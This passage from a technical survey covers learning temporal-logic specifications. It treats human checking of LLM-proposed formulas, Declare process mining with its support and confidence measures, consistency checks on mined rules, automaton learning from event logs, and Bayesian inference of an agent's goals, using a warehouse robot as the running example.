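Roy and Huang leave tests with human users to future work, but Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on people in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, starts with a few candidate formulas, normally from a language model, and shows users traces that satisfy some candidates but not others. Fifty crowdworkers, whom the researchers didn't expect to know any LTL, used it for three rules about a red light, such as that the light is on in exactly one state.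 The candidates in this test came from Greenman and colleagues' studies, in which people trained in LTL had written formulas for the same rules. Only one candidate for each rule was correct.

The crowdworkers ended with the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people in the two earlier studies. But choosing from a list that contains the right answer is easier than writing a formula, and the difference was statistically clear for only one of the three rules. Even with the right formula on the list, 44% of attempts failed, which is discouraging. The work was not especially long. In *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), the median user judged 13 traces when there were nine candidates and 8 when there were three.

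A test with regular expressions, which are patterns for text, compared reading with judging examples more directly. One group of 50 people chose from a list of expressions, and two other groups of 50 judged example strings. For a rule about strings of a's and b's, 22% of the first group were right, compared with 60% and 72% of the other two. For a rule about dates, every candidate was wrong, and 26% of the first group correctly rejected them all, compared with 70% and 66% of the other two. The differences were smaller for two other rules.

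### What a wrong answer does

Judging examples is easier than reading formulas, but people still make mistakes. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe labelled examples as often error-prone and instead let users choose among a few high-level descriptions of behaviour.

Roy and Huang's learner cannot detect or correct a wrong label. If the manager accepts ppd by mistake, the learner permanently deletes the delivery rule. No contradiction exposes the mistake, because one of the two formulas always remains. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 16 labels are correct is 0.95^16, or about 44%.

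L* is just as sensitive to wrong answers. Suppose the teacher wrongly accepts po in the worked run and no later test checks po again. L* then ends with a three-state DFA in which one step of waiting counts as a delivery, so the robot may wait one step and pick up a second object. A wrong answer can also make two equivalent prefixes look different, which adds a state that the rule doesn't need.

When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace judgements from *Little Tricky Logic*, they found that people had more trouble recognising traces that violate a formula than traces that satisfy it. If a manager has the same trouble judging traces against an unwritten rule, the learned rule will tend to be too permissive.

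PICK tolerates some errors by removing a candidate only after two judgements against it. In pilot rounds, a single judgement removed a candidate, and many participants eliminated every one. An empty list at least shows the user that something is wrong, a warning that Roy and Huang's learner cannot give. Another remedy is to ask three people about each trace and take the majority answer. If each person independently errs on 5% of traces, this reduces the error rate per trace to about 0.7% and raises the chance of labelling all 16 traces correctly to 89%. Majority voting does not help if all three people misunderstand the rule in the same way.

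### Language models as learners and teachers

A language model can act as the learner, as Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) showed in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*. The model proposes a regular expression, and a program that has access to the target returns counterexamples until the expression is right or the attempts run out. Models sometimes propose expressions that contradict earlier examples, so a separate check sends these back for repair. The model must also explain each proposal, and it receives its earlier explanation when it tries again.

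The smallest DFAs for the targets had 3 to 9 states. The hardest targets over the letters a, b and c had repetitions nested four deep. On these, gpt-oss-120B succeeded in 3.2% of runs when it received randomly chosen labelled strings, and in 38.1% with counterexamples and the full procedure. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, reached 85.7% with the full procedure. On targets with repetitions nested two deep, grouping counterexamples raised gpt-oss-120B's success rate from 47.6% to 85.7%. A grouped counterexample might cover all strings with any digit in a certain position, much like the schematic examples that ten Cate and colleagues studied.

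L* is guaranteed to learn all these languages, but it needs membership queries as well as counterexamples. A language model might have an advantage when events have meaningful names, such as "pickup" and "delivery", but experiments on strings of a's, b's and c's don't test this. The teacher in these experiments knew the target, so it never approved a wrong expression, but a manager with an unwritten rule could.

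As a teacher, a language model could answer far more questions than a manager would have patience for, but some of its answers would be wrong. In *ExPairT-LLM* (2025), Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen addressed this problem in a related task, choosing the best of several programs that a model has written. They point out that existing methods can fail because those methods assume the model always knows the correct output for an input. *ExPairT-LLM* instead shows the model two possible outputs and asks which suits the task better. It also asks for an input on which two programs behave differently, then runs both programs to check. This check catches a false claim that the programs differ, but not a false claim that they are the same.

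For automata and LTLf formulas, a program can decide whether two candidates are equivalent, so the model would only have to label traces. But without a written rule, no program can check those labels. Asking the same model several times is a weak safeguard, because it may repeat the same mistake. Since a wrong label can eliminate the correct rule, it would be safer to have the model propose candidate formulas, as in PICK, and let the manager label the few traces on which they disagree. A bad proposal would then only add a question or two for the manager.

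## Mining Declare rules from event logs

Many companies have an event log but nobody with time to answer a learning algorithm's queries. Researchers who study business processes have developed methods that learn from the log alone, an approach called *declarative process mining*. These methods search only for rules of a few fixed forms and keep those that hold often enough in the log.

### Rules instead of flowcharts

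A workflow management system is software that passes each case from one task to the next, usually by following a flowchart. Pesic and van der Aalst argued in *A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management* (2006) that a flowchart tends to prescribe more than intended. Suppose the only requirement is that nobody performs both task A and task B in the same case. A case could then include A five times, B once, or neither. A flowchart needs a decision step, a point at which someone makes the decision, and a condition for each branch, and it will usually let the chosen task run only once. These additions were not part of the requirement, and they may all need changing later.

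Pesic and van der Aalst start instead from all possible sequences and add rules that exclude the bad ones. Their flowchart for buying a book online requires both the book and the bill to arrive before the customer pays. Their rules require only that a bill comes before any payment, and that a customer who receives a book also receives a bill at some point. A customer may then pay before the book arrives, or refuse to pay for a damaged one. This approach suits work that depends on judgement, where a flowchart of every acceptable sequence would be enormous.

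The ConDec language expressed rules in temporal logic, but because formulas are hard to read, it hid each one behind a template with its own graphical symbol. It had more than twenty templates. ConDec later merged with related languages for web services and clinical guidelines to form Declare. That name first appeared in 2007, when Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented a prototype system in *DECLARE*.

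### The main templates

A *Declare template* is a rule pattern with a fixed temporal meaning and blanks for activities. Filling in the blanks gives a *constraint*, such as Response(pickup, delivery). For each rule, the last column of the table shows a trace that violates it when a is a pickup and b is a delivery.

| Template | Plain meaning | LTLf formula | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence(a) | a happens at least once | F a | d |
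| Response(a, b) | after every a, b happens at some point | G(a → F b) | dp |
| Precedence(a, b) | b happens only if a has happened before | (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b | d |
| Succession(a, b) | both Response(a, b) and Precedence(a, b) hold | G(a → F b) ∧ ((¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b) | d |
| AlternateResponse(a, b) | after every a, b happens before any further a | G(a → X(¬a U b)) | ppd |
| ChainResponse(a, b) | b comes immediately after every a | G(a → X b) | pod |
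| NotCoExistence(a, b) | a and b never happen in the same trace | ¬(F a ∧ F b) | pd |

The delivery rule is AlternateResponse(pickup, delivery), and Response(pickup, delivery) is a faulty simplification of it. ChainResponse implies AlternateResponse, which implies Response, so the three templates are strict, medium and loose versions of the same idea.

Templates spare users from writing formulas, but whoever defines a template still has to get its formula right. In *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*, Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024) adjusted two formulas from a published list of templates because the formulas didn't match the usual plain-language descriptions.

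A Declare specification is a set of constraints, and a trace must satisfy all of them. *Parallel Algorithms for the Automated Discovery of Declarative Process Models* (Maggi, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2018) models fracture treatment using eight activities and seven constraints. Every case starts with an examination, each X-ray needs its own risk check beforehand, and an X-ray must come before any cast or surgery. A patient who receives a cast must later have it removed, and rehabilitation must follow surgery. Within these limits, the doctor decides what to do and in which order.

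Most constraints have the form "if this happens, then that must hold". The event that triggers the constraint is its *activation*, and the condition that must then hold is its *target*. For the delivery rule, every pickup is an activation, and the target is a delivery before any further pickup. A trace without pickups satisfies the rule *vacuously*, because nothing in it triggers the rule.

### From a log to a list of rules

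Some early miners needed an expert to label each trace as compliant or not. Most later ones treat the whole log as examples of the process at work, and proceed roughly as follows:

1. The user chooses the templates, the activities and one or more thresholds.
2. The miner counts how many traces contain each activity and discards the rare ones. It then does the same for pairs of activities.
3. It fills the blanks of every template with the remaining activities, in every order. Each result is a candidate constraint.
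4. It checks every candidate against every trace and computes a score.
5. It keeps the candidates whose scores pass the thresholds.

Gold's obstacle to learning from positive traces doesn't arise when the sets of templates and activities are finite and every recorded trace obeys the rules. Real logs contain mistakes, so miners use thresholds instead of discarding a rule at its first violation.

Suppose the warehouse log covers ten shifts. The trace pd occurs six times, podpd twice, ppd once and o once. Five templates in the table, from Response to ChainResponse, relate two activities that both occur. Three activities form six ordered pairs, so these templates give 30 candidates. A 50% threshold in step 2 removes o, since only three traces contain it. Pickups and deliveries occur together in nine traces, so that pair stays in both orders, leaving ten candidates.

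Step 2 comes from *Apriori*, an algorithm that Agrawal and Srikant designed to find items that often occur together. It relies on the fact that a pair can't occur in more traces than either of its members, so the miner never has to count pairs that include a rare activity. This matters more in larger logs. With 45 activities there are 1,980 ordered pairs, and every two-activity template has to be checked for each one. (For templates such as NotCoExistence, the miner also counts the traces in which an activity is absent.)

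The pruning can discard important rules that rarely apply. If the robot makes an emergency stop in one shift out of a hundred, a 50% threshold removes any rule about what must follow the stop, even if the robot obeys it every time. Someone looking for safety rules would want a much lower threshold, or none.

For AlternateResponse, the check in step 4 amounts to running the three-state DFA for the delivery rule. Maggi and colleagues' algorithm reads a trace event by event and records whether a pickup still has no delivery and whether a second pickup occurred before that delivery. It separately records whether the trace contains any pickup.

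### Declare Miner and MINERful

The two main Declare miners differ in how they check constraints against the log. *Declare Miner*, first published in 2011, generated every possible constraint, translated each into an automaton and ran the log through it. A 2012 version added the Apriori step. Maggi and colleagues then replaced the automata with the faster event-by-event checks and split the work among parallel processes, either by template or by part of the log.

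*MINERful* doesn't check the candidates one by one. Di Ciccio and Mecella (2015), in *On the Discovery of Declarative Control Flows for Artful Processes*, describe it as a two-step method. It first reads every trace forwards and backwards and builds a table of counts for each pair of activities, such as how often a occurs with no later b, and how often a recurs before the next b. It then calculates the score of every constraint from these counts. For the delivery rule, the formula is

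1 − (pickups with no later delivery + pickups repeated before the next delivery) / (all pickups).

The ten-trace log has 12 pickups. Each is followed by a delivery later in its trace, but in the trace ppd, a second pickup occurs before the delivery. The score is therefore 1 − (0 + 1)/12, or 11/12.

The counts don't depend on the thresholds, so a user can try other thresholds without reading the log again. That was useful for MINERful's original purpose of reconstructing the working habits of professors, managers and researchers from their email. Logs extracted from email are unreliable, and Di Ciccio and Mecella expected users to repeat the mining several times on cleaner versions. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of traces, but with the square of both the trace length and the number of activities.

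In *Declarative Process Mining with MINERful, Reloaded* (2025), Iacometta and Di Ciccio applied MINERful 2.0 to a hospital's records of patients with sepsis. The program took 726 milliseconds on a laptop to find and simplify the rules. One rule, that a case starts with registration in the emergency room, held for 94.8% of patients.

### Support and confidence

The scores in step 4 are usually *support* and *confidence*. Support measures how much of the log a rule describes, and confidence measures how reliably the rule holds when something triggers it. Both can count either events or traces. Di Ciccio and Montali define the four versions like this:

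- *Event-based support* is the number of activations that meet the target, divided by the number of events in the log.
- *Event-based confidence* is the number of activations that meet the target, divided by the number of activations.
- *Trace-based support* is the number of traces that contain an activation and satisfy the rule, divided by the number of traces.
- *Trace-based confidence* is the number of traces that contain an activation and satisfy the rule, divided by the number of traces that contain an activation.

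None of them counts vacuous satisfaction in a rule's favour. The ten-trace log has 26 events, and nine of its traces contain a pickup. The three response rules have the following scores on this log.

| Rule for pickup and delivery | Event-based support | Event-based confidence | Trace-based support | Trace-based confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 12/26 = 46% | 12/12 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% | 9/9 = 100% |
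| AlternateResponse | 11/26 = 42% | 11/12 = 92% | 8/10 = 80% | 8/9 = 89% |
| ChainResponse | 9/26 = 35% | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% | 6/9 = 67% |

Counting events gives a trace partial credit for following a rule some of the time. Di Ciccio and Montali compare a trace that violates ChainResponse at one of its ten activations with another that violates it at all eight of its activations. A trace-based score treats the two alike, although the first follows the rule most of the time. Partial credit makes sense for a model of what usually happens. But if a rule states what is permitted, one violation makes the trace unacceptable, so trace-based scores are more suitable.

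Researchers define "support" in different ways. Chiariello and colleagues define it as the share of traces that satisfy the rule, including those that satisfy it vacuously. By that definition AlternateResponse has a support of 90%, because nine of the ten traces satisfy it, one of them (o) vacuously. In 2015, Di Ciccio and Mecella used "support" for such rules to mean what is now called event-based confidence. Depending on the definition, the support of the delivery rule in this log is 42%, 80%, 90% or 92%. A threshold taken from one paper may therefore select different rules in another paper's tool.

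Declare Miner lets the user choose whether vacuous traces count towards a rule's score. In an example with five traces, Maggi and colleagues set the threshold at 70%. One Precedence rule scores 80% if vacuous traces count and 60% if they don't, so the miner reports it only in the first case.

### DCR graphs and DisCoveR

Declare is not the only language for rules of this kind. *Dynamic Condition Response graphs*, or DCR graphs, replace formulas with marks that change as the work proceeds. Each activity has three marks, which record whether it has been done, whether it is pending (still has to be done) and whether it is included (currently available). Four kinds of arrow connect the activities:

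- A *condition* arrow from a to b means that b can't happen until a has happened, unless a is currently excluded.
- A *response* arrow from a to b means that a makes b pending.
- An *exclude* arrow from a to b means that a makes b unavailable.
- An *include* arrow from a to b means that a makes b available again.

A trace is acceptable if every activity was included and had its conditions met when it happened, and no included activity is still pending at the end. Three arrows express the delivery rule: a pickup makes a delivery pending, a pickup excludes further pickups, and a delivery includes them again. The trace ppd is unacceptable because the first pickup excludes the second, and p is unacceptable because the delivery is still pending when the shift ends.

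*DisCoveR* (Back, Slaats and colleagues, 2020) mines these graphs from a log. It looks for several Declare patterns that hold throughout the log, translates them into arrows, then adds more arrows and removes some that seem redundant. Like MINERful, it works from summary statistics of the log. It has no threshold for tolerating violations, because the graph it returns accepts every recorded trace.

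Back and colleagues tested DisCoveR on data from the 2019 Process Discovery Contest, in which it came second. The organisers supplied training logs from ten processes and checked the entrants' verdicts on separate test traces. DisCoveR classified 96.1% of 900 test traces correctly, wrongly accepting 30 unacceptable traces and wrongly rejecting 5 acceptable ones. MINERful reached 92.2% with its best settings, but they had fixed its support threshold at 100% for comparability, so like DisCoveR it couldn't tolerate any violations. DisCoveR took 3 to 24 milliseconds per log, and MINERful took about 650 to 1,060.

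An older miner for DCR graphs did much worse, scoring 50.4%, no better than guessing. It starts with every possible constraint and removes only those that some recorded trace violates. Each training log had just 40 traces, too few to rule out all the accidental regularities, so the miner usually kept more than a thousand constraints and rejected nearly all the acceptable test traces. A miner evidently needs some way to limit the number of rules, even when no trace contradicts them.

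The contest can measure accuracy because its traces come from known models, which determine the correct verdicts. The result is weaker evidence about logs that contain mistakes. DisCoveR must accept every trace in its input log, so a single recorded ppd stops it from returning the delivery rule.

### What the threshold decides

Other miners can still return the delivery rule from the ten-trace log, but whether they do depends on the threshold. If the user relies on trace-based confidence, the results are these:

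| Threshold | Strictest response rule kept | Status of ppd | Status of pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Response | permitted | permitted |
| 80% | AlternateResponse | mistake | permitted |
| 60% | ChainResponse | mistake | mistake |

At a threshold of 90%, the result for ppd depends on the unit of counting, even though the robot's behaviour is the same. AlternateResponse passes when counted by events (92%) but fails when counted by traces (89%).

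The user can't tell from the log which setting is right. In one warehouse, the robot is allowed to carry only one object at a time, and on one shift it picked up a second by mistake. In another, it is allowed to carry two small parcels together but seldom has a reason to. Either warehouse could produce these ten traces, and a longer log wouldn't help the user tell them apart. If 1,000 out of 10,000 traces were ppd, the user would know precisely that double pickups occur in a tenth of shifts, but not whether they are allowed.

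Outside knowledge could help. If engineers had tested the robot and found that it makes this mistake in at most 1% of shifts, then 1,000 double pickups in 10,000 shifts could not all be mistakes. Knowing the error rate would help little with only ten shifts, because a robot with a 1% error rate has nearly a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in that time.

The same difficulty arises in the hospital log, where the stakes are higher. Registration didn't come first for about 5% of the sepsis patients. Staff may have broken a rule, somebody may have entered the data late, or the rule may allow treatment to come first in an emergency. Iacometta and Di Ciccio generated an artificial log with such exceptions and suggested an extreme emergency as a reason for them. They kept rules with a confidence of at least 85%. A threshold of 90% would remove two of the seven rules they list, including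 the rule that patients receive intravenous antibiotics before admission to a normal ward.

A rule with a high score isn't necessarily a requirement either. In the ten-trace log, o never happens twice in the same shift, so the rule "at most one other event per shift" has a confidence of 100%. But it would forbid pood, in which the robot just takes a longer route. Precedence(pickup, delivery) also has a confidence of 100%, probably because the robot can't deliver what it hasn't picked up. Montali notes in *AI for Declarative Processes* (2024) that the constraints on a process can reflect physical limits, legal requirements or good practice. A miner expresses all of these in the same form, along with habits and coincidences, and confidence scores can't be used to distinguish them.

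Someone who knows the process usually can. The company DCR Solutions has built DisCoveR into its modelling software, where users act out a few scenarios and the miner suggests arrows. Its consultants turn the suggestions into questions, such as whether approving a case removes the option of rejecting it. Users choose which arrows to add and can record their reasons. Back and colleagues report, from informal observation in workshops, that users welcomed this and seemed to find modelling easier. For the warehouse, the corresponding question is whether the robot may ever pick up a second object before delivering the first.

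## From a list of mined rules to a usable specification

Miners tend to return more rules than people want to read. One miner returned 238 rules that hold without exception in the hospital's sepsis log. Some rules in such a list are trivial, many follow from others, and rules mined at lower thresholds can contradict one another.

### Counting only the cases that trigger a rule

A score that ignores vacuous satisfaction depends on knowing what triggers the rule (its activation), and the formula doesn't always determine this. Some early checks parsed the formula to find the activation, so equivalent formulas could have different activations. Another check looked for state changes in the rule's automaton. For Precedence(pickup, delivery), it identified the pickup as the activation, although the delivery is the event that needs justifying.

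Cecconi, Di Ciccio and colleagues leave the choice to the user in *Interestingness of traces in declarative process mining*. Their miner, Janus, works with *reactive constraints*, which pair an activation with a formula that must be true whenever the activation happens. The formula may refer to the past as well as the future. For the delivery rule, the activation is p and the formula is X(¬p U d).

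Janus scores each trace by the share of its activations at which the formula is true, or 0 if it has no activations. Support is the average score over all traces, and confidence is the average over traces with at least one activation. In the ten-trace warehouse log, eight traces score 1. The trace ppd scores ½ because only its second pickup meets the condition, and o scores 0 because it has no activations. The delivery rule has a support of 8.5/10, or 85%, and a confidence of 8.5/9, or 94%.

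A rule can be triggered often and still be trivial. "Whenever the robot picks something up, its power is on" has a confidence of 100% because the power is on at every step. Cecconi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the interestingness of temporal logic behavioral specifications in process mining*, therefore borrowed further measures from the analysis of shopping baskets. One is *lift*, the probability that activation and target occur together divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The power rule has a lift of 1, which means that the target is equally likely with or without the activation. The delivery rule has a lift of about 2, because its target is true at 93% of pickups but at only 45% of all steps when every trace is weighted equally, regardless of length.

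Another option is to measure how much repair a violation needs. *Learning Temporal Properties from Event Logs via Sequential Analysis* (Chiariello, 2024) goes through the log one trace at a time and counts the events that must be added or removed for each trace to satisfy the rule. The test accepts the rule once the running total is low enough for the number of traces read, and rejects it if the total gets too high. This copes well with noise and often needs only part of the log. But a trace that doesn't trigger the rule needs no repair, so it counts as evidence for the rule, and vacuity is a problem again. The limits also have to suit the template, because one edit is always enough to repair a violation of Response, while a trace that breaks ExclusiveChoice (one activity or the other, but not both) may need several.

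### Scoring the whole set

All these scores rate one rule at a time, and they can be a poor guide to the set as a whole. Suppose one rule holds at all 100 of its activations and another at one of its two. Their average confidence is 75%, although only one activation in 102 is a violation. Single-rule scores can also make a set look better than it is. In the trace abcdef, each of the six rules from "never a" to "never f" holds at five of the six events, yet every event breaks one of them.

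Both examples come from *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues, 2023), which treats the whole set of rules as one large reactive constraint. An event activates the set if it activates at least one rule, and satisfies the set if it satisfies every rule it activates. As for a single rule, the log provides estimates of the probabilities of activation and target, which are used to calculate confidence, lift and the other measures. The set of six prohibitions has a confidence of 0 on abcdef.

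Cecconi and colleagues ran three miners on seven real logs, raising the confidence threshold in steps of five percentage points. On three of the logs, they obtained rule sets whose overall confidence was below the threshold that each of their rules had passed, even at thresholds above 70%. On the other four, this happened only at lower thresholds. They also split the 238 sepsis rules at random into five groups. All five had a confidence of 100%, but their support ranged from 0.3% to 68%, so one group hardly ever applied.

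Low confidence does not mean that the rules contradict each other, since a trace made up of other activities obeys all six prohibitions. Checking whether any trace could satisfy a set of rules requires their automata.

### Redundant and contradictory rules

The *product* of two DFAs is a DFA that runs both on the same trace. Each of its states is a pair, one state from each machine. It accepts a trace when both machines accept it, so its language is the intersection of their languages.

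AlternateResponse(pickup, delivery) has the states idle, carrying and failed, and Response(pickup, delivery) has the states *clear* (accepting) and *owing* (not accepting). Four of the six possible pairs of states are reachable.

| State of the product | After p | After d | After o | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle, clear | carrying, owing | idle, clear | idle, clear | yes |
| carrying, owing | failed, owing | idle, clear | carrying, owing | no |
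| failed, owing | failed, owing | failed, clear | failed, owing | no |
| failed, clear | failed, owing | failed, clear | failed, clear | no |

An accepting pair is reachable, so the language isn't empty and the two rules are compatible. No reachable pair has idle on the left and owing on the right, so Response accepts every trace that AlternateResponse accepts, and dropping Response leaves the language unchanged. Dropping AlternateResponse would change it, because the trace ppd leads to (failed, clear), where only Response accepts.

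Redundancy can also come from rules that look unrelated. Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Inconsistencies and Redundancies in Declarative Process Models*, give a log of two traces, abababc and ababac. A miner will correctly find that every trace starts with a and ends with c. It will also find that b and c occur only after a, and that every a and every b is eventually followed by c. The first two rules already imply these four.

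Contradictions come from thresholds below 100%. Suppose a warehouse has unreliable sensors, and a third of its traces are pd, a third are p and a third are o. Existence(pickup) fails only on o, Response(pickup, delivery) only on p, and NotCoExistence(pickup, delivery) only on pd. Each rule holds in two thirds of the traces, so a threshold of 60% keeps all three. Together they require a pickup, and therefore a delivery, but forbid a trace from having both, so no trace can satisfy them all. Any two of the rules are compatible, so checking them in pairs wouldn't reveal the contradiction.

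The risk of conflict grows with the number of rules. If each of n rules fails on at most a share v of the traces, then at most a share nv of the traces break at least one rule. If nv is below 1, some recorded trace therefore satisfies every rule. With a threshold of 95%, 19 rules cannot conflict, but 20 might. For 238 rules, the threshold would have to be above 99.6% for this argument to rule out a conflict. The guarantee does not hold if the miner counts activations instead of traces, because every trace may then contain a few violations.

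Finding the best consistent subset would require comparing all subsets, which is infeasible for hundreds of rules. Di Ciccio and colleagues instead look for a good subset, using a number of checks that grows only polynomially with the number of rules. Their program ranks the rules by a criterion the user chooses and multiplies their automata together one at a time. If a new rule leaves the language unchanged, the program discards it. If the language becomes empty, the program tries a looser version of the rule, such as Response in place of AlternateResponse, and otherwise leaves the rule out. The order affects the result even when no rules conflict. If Response comes before AlternateResponse, both change the language when added, so a further check is needed to remove Response afterwards. The individual checks can also require a lot of computation, since the product of n three-state automata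 may have up to 3^n states.

A consistent specification can still be wrong. If Response ranks lowest among the three conflicting warehouse rules and the program drops it, the remaining rules require the robot to pick something up and never deliver anything. As Iacometta and Di Ciccio describe, MINERful now removes redundancies and inconsistencies as part of its ordinary cycle, which is convenient but may hide the choice of which rule to drop from the user. Showing the user the conflict would be safer. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) measures how severe each inconsistency is, so that people can decide what to repair first.

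### Letting negative traces choose

A rule that only describes a habit, such as "at most one other event per shift" in the ten-trace log, can pass all these checks. Only an acceptable trace that breaks the rule could show that it isn't required. To detect rules that are too loose, we need traces that somebody has marked as unacceptable.

Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Business Process models expressed as DNF or CNF formulae of Declare*, adapted an older rule learner to use such labels. It joins constraints with "and" until the combination rejects every negative trace. If the combination has also lost some positive traces, the learner builds another for those and connects the two with "or". At each step it picks the constraint with the highest gain,

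p × [log(p/(p + n)) − log(P/(P + N))],

where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative traces still to be dealt with, p and n are the numbers of those that satisfy the constraint, and the logarithms are to base 10.

Suppose pd, d and pod are positive traces and p and ppd are negative. Response accepts all three positive traces but also ppd, so its gain is 3 × log(0.75/0.6), or 0.29. AlternateResponse accepts only the three positive traces, so its gain is 0.67. ChainResponse rejects both negative traces but also pod, so its gain is 0.44. Without the negative traces, Response and AlternateResponse would have tied, because both accept every positive trace.

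The negative traces don't always lead to the right rule, though. The learner starts from the loosest templates and tightens them as needed, so it may stop at another combination that separates the labels. For example, "at least one delivery, and at most one pickup" classifies all five traces correctly but wrongly rejects podpd.

Something similar happened in the experiments by Chesani and colleagues. They used an artificial log of loan applications with 64,000 positive traces and three sets of negative ones, each of which broke a single known rule. For one set, both the version described above and its mirror image (an "and" of "or"s) returned the broken rule. The other two sets broke precedence rules, and for one of these, neither version found the rule. The mirror version, for example, reported that the appraisal of the property comes immediately after the application, which separates the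 traces perfectly. For the last set, the mirror version found the expected rule and the other returned three constraints that also separated the traces. Each run took between 5 and 27 minutes. On a real log of cervical screening, with 55 positive and 102 negative traces, both versions took a few seconds, but Chesani and colleagues didn't test the resulting formulas on further patients.

In real logs, the label often records how a case turned out, which the order of events may not determine. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) gives an example of two cases with the same three activities in the same order, only one of which is desirable. No Declare rule can separate them. Chesani and colleagues' learner sets aside the traces it can't separate and returns them with the model, so the user can at least investigate them.

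### Learning an automaton from the log instead

The methods so far all depend on a list of templates. As Agostinelli, Bergami and colleagues pointed out in *Discovering Declarative Process Model Behavior from Event Logs via Model Learning*, such a miner only tests candidates against the log, so it can't find a regularity that no template describes. They tried state merging instead. Since their logs had no negative traces, they used MDL (minimum description length), a variant of RPNI that merges states only if doing so improves a score. On five real logs, MDL's automata had between 5 and 48 states, compared with between 512 and 2,048 for the product automata of Declare Miner's rules.

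In *Process mining meets model learning*, Agostinelli, Chiariello and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on the same logs and added RPNI, EDSM and a modern version of L*. RPNI and EDSM need negative traces, so they labelled every trace of at least average length as negative. These labels don't depend on whether a trace breaks a rule, so the two algorithms were learning to tell short traces from long ones, and the experiment can't show how well they would learn from real violations. MDL and Declare Miner received only the short traces, and Declare Miner kept only rules that all of these satisfied. The table gives the number of states.

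| Log | Activities | MDL | RPNI | EDSM | Declare Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 36 | 42 | 185 | none in 24 hours | 435 |
| Traffic fines | 11 | 8 | 23 | 21 | 121 |
| Sepsis patients | 16 | 4 | 39 | 55 | 631 |
| Reimbursements | 34 | 8 | 39 | 38 | 3,565 |
| Travel permits | 51 | 8 | 51 | 59 | 182,763 |

For the travel permits, MDL took about two seconds and Declare Miner almost eleven hours.

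Small automata are useful only if they describe the log well. Agostinelli and colleagues measured *precision* by comparing the short runs of events that an automaton allows with those that occur in the log. MDL was more precise than Declare Miner on all four logs where they could measure both. For sepsis, at the shortest run length, MDL scored 0.67 and Declare Miner scored 0.36. At the longest length they tried, both scored below 0.05. *Generalisation*, the extent to which a model covers traces withheld from the learner, was above 0.96 for every method that finished. A high generalisation score alone does not show that a model is good, because an automaton that accepts every trace scores 1.

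L* produced no automaton for any of the real logs. Agostinelli and colleagues attribute this to the number of different behaviours in the logs, but the teacher was probably a major cause too. It answered yes to a membership query only if the trace was among the recorded positive ones, so it rejected every unrecorded trace, however harmless. L* therefore had to reproduce the list of recorded traces. It did finish on 17 artificial logs generated from 3 to 10 Declare constraints, but its automata had 24 to 429 states, while MDL's had 2 to 5. Agostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they adapted the algorithm to work without people, and they plan to try it with users. Until someone does, these results are evidence that a log is a bad teacher, but they reveal little about L* itself.

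The comparison of sizes is also a little unfair to Declare. Agostinelli and colleagues call its product automata "spaghetti-like" and impossible to analyse by hand, but people would normally read the list of rules and leave the product to a program. A manager who finds AlternateResponse too strict can delete that line or replace it with Response. Making the same change in a DFA means redrawing transitions, and MDL's eight-state automaton for travel permits has 107 of them. A DFA may, however, capture a rule outside the templates, or even one outside LTLf, such as an even number of inspections.

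A program can check whether every trace that a learned DFA accepts also satisfies a given LTLf formula, using the same kind of test that identifies redundant rules. Running this check for each template produces a readable list of rules that the accepted traces all satisfy, but the list omits any behaviour that the templates can't express.

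## Inferring the goal of an agent that plans

Miners describe a log the same way regardless of who produced it. If the traces come from an agent pursuing a goal, the agent's choices provide further information, but it may fail to achieve that goal. Suppose the warehouse robot picks up an object, takes it to the drop-off point and tries to release it, but the gripper jams and the shift ends. The trace is po, which breaks the delivery rule. A learner that treats every demonstration as a positive example would have to discard the rule, although anyone watching would conclude that the robot meant to deliver the object. To reach the same conclusion, a learner needs a record of the robot's actions as well as the resulting events.

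Bayes' theorem turns the problem into a calculation. For a candidate specification φ,

Pr(φ | demonstrations) ∝ Pr(demonstrations | φ) × Pr(φ).

The *prior*, Pr(φ), is how plausible φ was before the demonstrations were observed. The *likelihood*, Pr(demonstrations | φ), is the probability that an agent with the goal φ would produce these demonstrations. To calculate the likelihood, the learner needs a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves, and the methods differ mainly in which model they use.

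Researchers first used this approach to infer rewards, and called it *inverse reinforcement learning*. The inferred reward usually depends only on the current state, so it can't express a rule about history. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) extends the method to reward machines, but most work on rules about history infers a specification instead. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives two main ways to obtain a temporal-logic specification for a robot, which are learning it from examples of behaviour and having a person state it.

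### Crediting success beyond chance

Demonstrations are evidence for a specification φ only if they satisfy it more often than random actions would. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) derives a score from this idea. Let q be the probability that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random satisfies φ, and let p be the demonstrator's success rate. The *principle of maximum entropy* selects the most random of the many distributions over traces that have a success rate of p.

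That distribution changes the total probability of the satisfying traces from q to p and leaves their relative probabilities alone. Each satisfying trace therefore becomes p/q times as probable as it was under random actions. Each violating trace becomes (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as probable. If a share p of m independent demonstrations satisfy φ, multiplying these factors and taking the logarithm gives

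m × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The likelihood also includes the probability of each demonstration under random actions, but this is the same for every specification, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The expression in square brackets is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between success rates of p and q, measured in *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

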